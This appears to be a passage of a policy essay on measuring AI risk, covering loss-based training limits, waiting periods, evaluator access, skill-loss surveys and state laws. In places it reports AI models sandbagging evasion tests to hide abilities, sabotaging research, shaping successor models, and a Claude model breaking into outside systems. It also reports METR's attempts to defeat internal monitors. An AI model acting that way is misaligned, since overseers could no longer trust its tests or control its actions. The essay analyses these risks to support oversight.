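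In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest here because it is preparing to do this work itself. Still, METR's visit to Anthropic supports the warning. METR had a good deal of access, but the public couldn't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. A contract could partly fix this by listing in advance a few figures the company may not redact, such as the slope of its capability index and the date staff began using each model.

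Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This is better than a general inspection because it can produce a clear failure. For the abrupt route, a useful claim to test would be "our monitors would catch a model that tried to sabotage research". METR has already tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

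Companies also need to agree on their response before a signal appears. If it appears six months before the last point at which a response would work, quarterly measurement could use up three of those months and a 16-week delay the rest, leaving no time to decide what to do. A simple plan might have two steps. After one unusually high reading, the company repeats the tests within two weeks and informs its evaluators and the regulator. After a second such reading, it stops using the new model for research until the evaluators have checked its monitoring.

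Few such plans exist for research automation. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed levels of its automation metrics that would trigger limits. They also cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Anthropic's trouble with its own acceleration threshold illustrates this difficulty. But a vague line has a worse problem, because a company under pressure can always decide that it hasn't crossed it.

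### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Two proposals from late 2026 would tie such a response to specific numbers. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for long, because methods for aligning and monitoring models were not good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* adds that he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to make such commitments binding.

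*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki proposes this because he believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki doesn't know what they will be.

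At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI's models since early 2026, loss would cross that narrow window in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Evaluators would therefore need their tests ready before the first model entered the window.

A limit shared by several companies also needs a common scale. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one company divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, with a loss of 0.70 on each, and another divides it into 350 tokens, with a loss of 0.50. Both models have a total loss of 175, so they predict the passage equally well. But if companies had to stop when loss fell below 0.68 per token, only the second would have to stop. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this, provided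 everyone uses the same text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set.

### Objections, and Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan replied for Anthropic that a limit on loss would stop the wrong models. He used OpenAI's published figures and Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and a score of 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and a score of 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, which is a serious weakness in a safety limit.

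His other objections concern how companies would react. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. He also worries about companies shifting to reinforcement learning, because Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of practice environments contributed to recent incidents.

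Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give Z zero probability, so its loss on any text containing the letter would be infinite, and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal its hidden abilities.

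Larsen and colleagues are more worried that algorithms would keep improving while the limit held. The unused improvements would pile up, and a company could apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed, or another company could steal them. If the forum writer gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of pretraining ideas at once in 2026, the sharp fall in its models' loss shows what the end of a limit might look like. Larsen and colleagues also think that further training may already be enough to turn present base models into superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome the limit, because a delay is worth having unless the harm from the later catch-up outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

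Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures are better than loss alone for detecting an abrupt jump because they cover reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out. The evasion tests also measure control more directly than any capability score does, since a very capable model is less dangerous if people can reliably see what it does.

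Each of the three measures has a weak point. Companies can train for known benchmarks, so AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests including private benchmarks in a capability limit. A model that recognises a test of evasion may let the monitors catch it, hiding its ability to evade them. The speed-up from AI is the hardest to measure, and Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether a factor of 1.97 should count as "less than two". A company can measure loss before it has finished a model, so a sensible limit would use loss as an early trigger for extra testing and use the other measures to decide whether to stop.

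### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's proposal limits how a company uses a new model, not how capable the model may be. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model in AI research. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. The AI Futures Project's best guess is much longer, perhaps nine months.

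Suppose a company would need 180 days to build its next model with its current AI, and a newly finished model makes that work 1.5 times as fast. If the company waits *W* days before using the newly finished model, it works at the old speed during the wait, so the next model takes *W* + (180 − *W*)/1.5 days.

| Wait | Days to the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 14 days | 125 |
| 60 days | 140 |
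| 90 days | 150 |
| 9 months | At least 180 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay this company's next model by about five days. The proposed legal wait would slow the company moderately, and more if AI helped more. If the new model tripled the pace, a 90-day wait would double the time to the next model, from 60 days to 120. The wait causes little delay without a feedback loop and more as the loop strengthens, which is useful in a safety rule.

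The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. The AI Futures Project adds that a long wait would delay when AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, recording the hours used, the person responsible, the model and the data. An auditor could then check compliance by searching the log for research jobs that ran a model too soon. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat a basic version of this system, but they think further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

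If "much stronger" meant a gain of 5 points on some index, a company could avoid the wait entirely by releasing a new internal model every few weeks, each 4 points better than the last. To prevent this, the rule should compare each model with the last one that went through the full wait.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that it has moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains about 3 points on its index in six weeks. The delay is small, but it shows that a leading company can postpone a training run without an emergency. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude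 model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other company will follow.

### Asking the same questions for years

Nearly all the monitoring described above would fail to detect a gradual loss of control, because a company could stay below every capability limit while its customers forgot how to work without its models.

To detect a gradual decline in what people can do without AI, somebody has to record what they can do now, even if the first measurements are crude. An office that first times its staff without AI in 2030 may find that they need three weeks to restore a service, but it won't know whether they would have needed three days in 2026. Most early measurements wouldn't lead to anything dramatic, which is one reason nobody is collecting them.

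A gradual loss of control can take years to show up in surveys. Suppose a statistical office asks 1,000 firms whether they could do their accounts without AI within a week, and about half say yes. If the true share falls by 2 percentage points a year, the surveys will take more than two years to show a drop larger than the sampling error. Monthly surveys would add expense and noise without giving much earlier warning. The office gains more from keeping the wording of its questions the same, and from running the old and new versions side by side when it must change the wording. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics ran old and new versions of its employment survey together for 18 months before it introduced the redesigned survey in 1994.

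National statistical offices are better suited than AI companies to monitoring a gradual loss of control. They already survey firms every year, they have legal protection from ministers who dislike the results, and they will probably still exist in 2040. Anthropic's usage index is valuable, but it covers only one company's customers, and that company can change its product or stop publishing.

Firms and public offices would have to run their own drills in working without AI. An outside body should choose the date and the task, and record results for new and experienced staff separately. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning, without making them much faster on average. An office's average score could therefore stay steady for years while experienced staff compensated for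 recruits who had never learned the work.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations track over the years who belongs to the groups that can settle decisions. The US standards agency, NIST, could add this tracking to its existing risk measurements.

As with the committee of five, counting seats gives a late warning, so the minimum has to be based on what people can decide without AI votes. On a board of nine that decides by majority, five members can settle a vote. The number of all-human groups of five falls from 126 to 56, 21, 6 and finally 1 as AI takes four seats. A rule that required a human majority would allow all four replacements, while one that required at least 21 of these groups would allow only two. Neither rule would detect AI controlling which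 proposals reach the board, so members should also see a random sample of the proposals that AI rejected.

### Why limit the total instead of the step

In a gradual loss of control, every step looks acceptable. Suppose an agency needs approval for any change that moves more than 5% of its decisions to AI. If it moves 2% each quarter, it will have moved 40% after five years without ever needing approval.

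Lowering the threshold to 1% wouldn't help for long, because the agency could take smaller steps, and reviewers would soon be approving hundreds of harmless changes. Judging each step by its effect on staff wouldn't help either. If each change left staff able to do 97% of what they could do before it, no reasonable reviewer would object, but after 20 such changes staff could do only 54% of what they could do at the start.

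A limit on accumulated change compares the present with a fixed date. If the agency needed a review whenever AI's share had risen by 10 percentage points since 2026, the review would come in the fifth or sixth quarter, however small the steps. The date has to stay fixed because comparing each year with the previous one would limit only the size of each step.

Combining readings from several quarters also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose officials normally catch 80% of planted errors, and an auditor plants 50 each quarter. The sampling error for one quarter is nearly 6 points, so a fall to 72% could easily be chance. Over two years the auditor plants 400 errors and the sampling error shrinks to 2 points, so the same fall is very unlikely to be chance.

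This kind of limit can fail too. Nobody knows whether the dangerous level is 10 points or 60, so crossing the limit should lead to a drill and a public explanation, with a ban only if the drill goes badly. Each agency may also stay within its own limit while a hundred of them each hand a tenth of their work to the same model. Governments would need to track the total for each supplier across all agencies, as well as the total for each agency.

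### What current rules collect

Existing American rules focus more on sudden events than on gradual change. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to publish their safety practices. The main rules differ in their other requirements.

| Rule | What large AI developers must provide | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of an incident's discovery |
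| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year, from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Internal safety team and outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

The reporting deadlines are short enough, since the time horizon grows by about a tenth in 15 days. But they apply only once a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of the cases in which Claude broke into outside systems. Requiring companies to search for incidents regularly would help more than shortening the deadlines.

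California comes closest to monitoring for a jump, because its law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state relies on the developers' own assessments, and the emergency office that receives the summaries may lack the staff to question them.

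The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. On the current trend, the time horizon will grow about twelvefold between now and the start of 2028. A yearly audit can still show whether a company follows its own rules, but it can't give early warning of a jump.

Definitions based on computing power may miss important models. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a training run, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to 机器之心. The legal count also includes later training, so some of them may still qualify. But as algorithms improve, fewer important models will exceed a fixed threshold.

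The White House accord of September 2026 is broader but voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to its first deadline, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. Mowshowitz says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks discussing limits on loss could help meet the accord's aims. The minimum standards could conveniently include monthly capability measurements and a fixed list of figures that companies must disclose.

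None of these rules requires data on the gradual route. No state asks how many high-stakes decisions people still make, how many errors they catch, or how long they would need to take the work back. Regulators in some industries do test people directly. The United States licenses nuclear reactor operators, for example, and Bodkin and colleagues cite this as a precedent for examining staff on their understanding.

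### False alarms and missed warnings

Frequent measurement produces more false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Nine indicators checked this way would give about five false alarms a year, and people would stop responding after the second or third.

Waiting for two high readings in a row reduces one indicator's yearly chance of a false alarm from 46% to about 3%, if the errors are independent. It also delays the alarm by a month, during which the time horizon grows by a fifth. Consecutive scores from the same tests won't have fully independent errors, so the second reading should use different tests.

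How sure people should be before they respond depends on the costs. Let *C* be the cost of responding to a false alarm and *L* the loss that a timely response would prevent. A response is worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is about 5%, or 9% if the response works only half the time. If *L* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%. Responses that cost less should therefore start on weaker evidence. A six-week delay in pretraining seems to cost little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A worldwide halt would cost far more and would need much stronger evidence.

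False alarms cost even less on the gradual route. An office that keeps ten more trained clerks than it turns out to need has wasted ten salaries. But that cost recurs every year and the benefit may never be visible, so managers will be tempted to cut the spending. Rules should fix it for several years at a time.

### Targets and secrets

Any measure that triggers a restriction gives people a reason to distort it. An office that must restore its service within three days may keep one expert team for the drill and let everyone else's skills fade. A company with a limit on its capability score may stop testing the model on tasks it has just learned to do. Choosing the tasks at random, keeping some tests private and paying the auditors from a common fund help to reduce this distortion.

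It also helps to read measures together. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the defects found in its work both rose at the same time, that would be more worrying than either rise alone. A company can manipulate one figure fairly easily, but would find it harder to manipulate both without creating a mismatch that an auditor would notice. Lorica argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention in 2027 as model performance.

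Secrecy is the larger obstacle for the abrupt route, because AI companies hold nearly all the data. Pachocki admits that publishing loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but says the urgency outweighed this. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments publish industry totals. Suitable figures include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to subvert research, and the allocation of computing power.

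An industry average can hide a jump at a single company. If one of six companies doubles its pace and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 17%. A government should therefore also publish the highest figure, without naming the company. This could tell the public a good deal without exposing trade secrets, because the ratio of a company's current slope to last year's doesn't reveal the company's methods. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

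By contrast, most of the data needed to monitor the gradual route have never been collected, and few are secret. A ministry that times its clerks' work for a day has no competitors to hide the results from, though it may worry about bad press.

### Why not choose one regime now?

Trained evaluators are scarce, and a government that tried to monitor everything might do it all badly. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could argue that surveys designed to run until 2040 are a distraction, while someone who doesn't expect such researchers until 2050 could say the same of monthly tests and evaluators in every laboratory.

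The two kinds of monitoring hardly compete for staff. Monitoring for a jump needs a few hundred machine learning specialists with access to a handful of companies, while monitoring for a slow handover needs existing statisticians, office managers and auditors. The main overlap is evaluators inside AI companies, who could check capability scores and question staff about AI-written research in the same visit.

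Precautions against one route can worsen the other. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, with 51% going to customers. This would slow a jump, but moving chips from research to customers also makes AI cheaper and more plentiful for firms deciding whether to keep their staff. A government that monitored only capability would miss this second effect.

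A rule that people must understand AI-led research before it goes into a new model would protect their skills and slow the feedback loop. Measures like this deserve priority while the route is uncertain, because they help under either route.

Anthropic's scores may show by late 2027 whether its pace is still rising. Until then, monthly tests of internal models are the only way to avoid being surprised. If the pace turns out to be steady, the company can test less often. The surveys and drills are cheaper, but waiting for certainty before starting them would leave a gap that later spending can't fill, because in 2030 nobody will be able to find out what an office could have done without AI in 2027.
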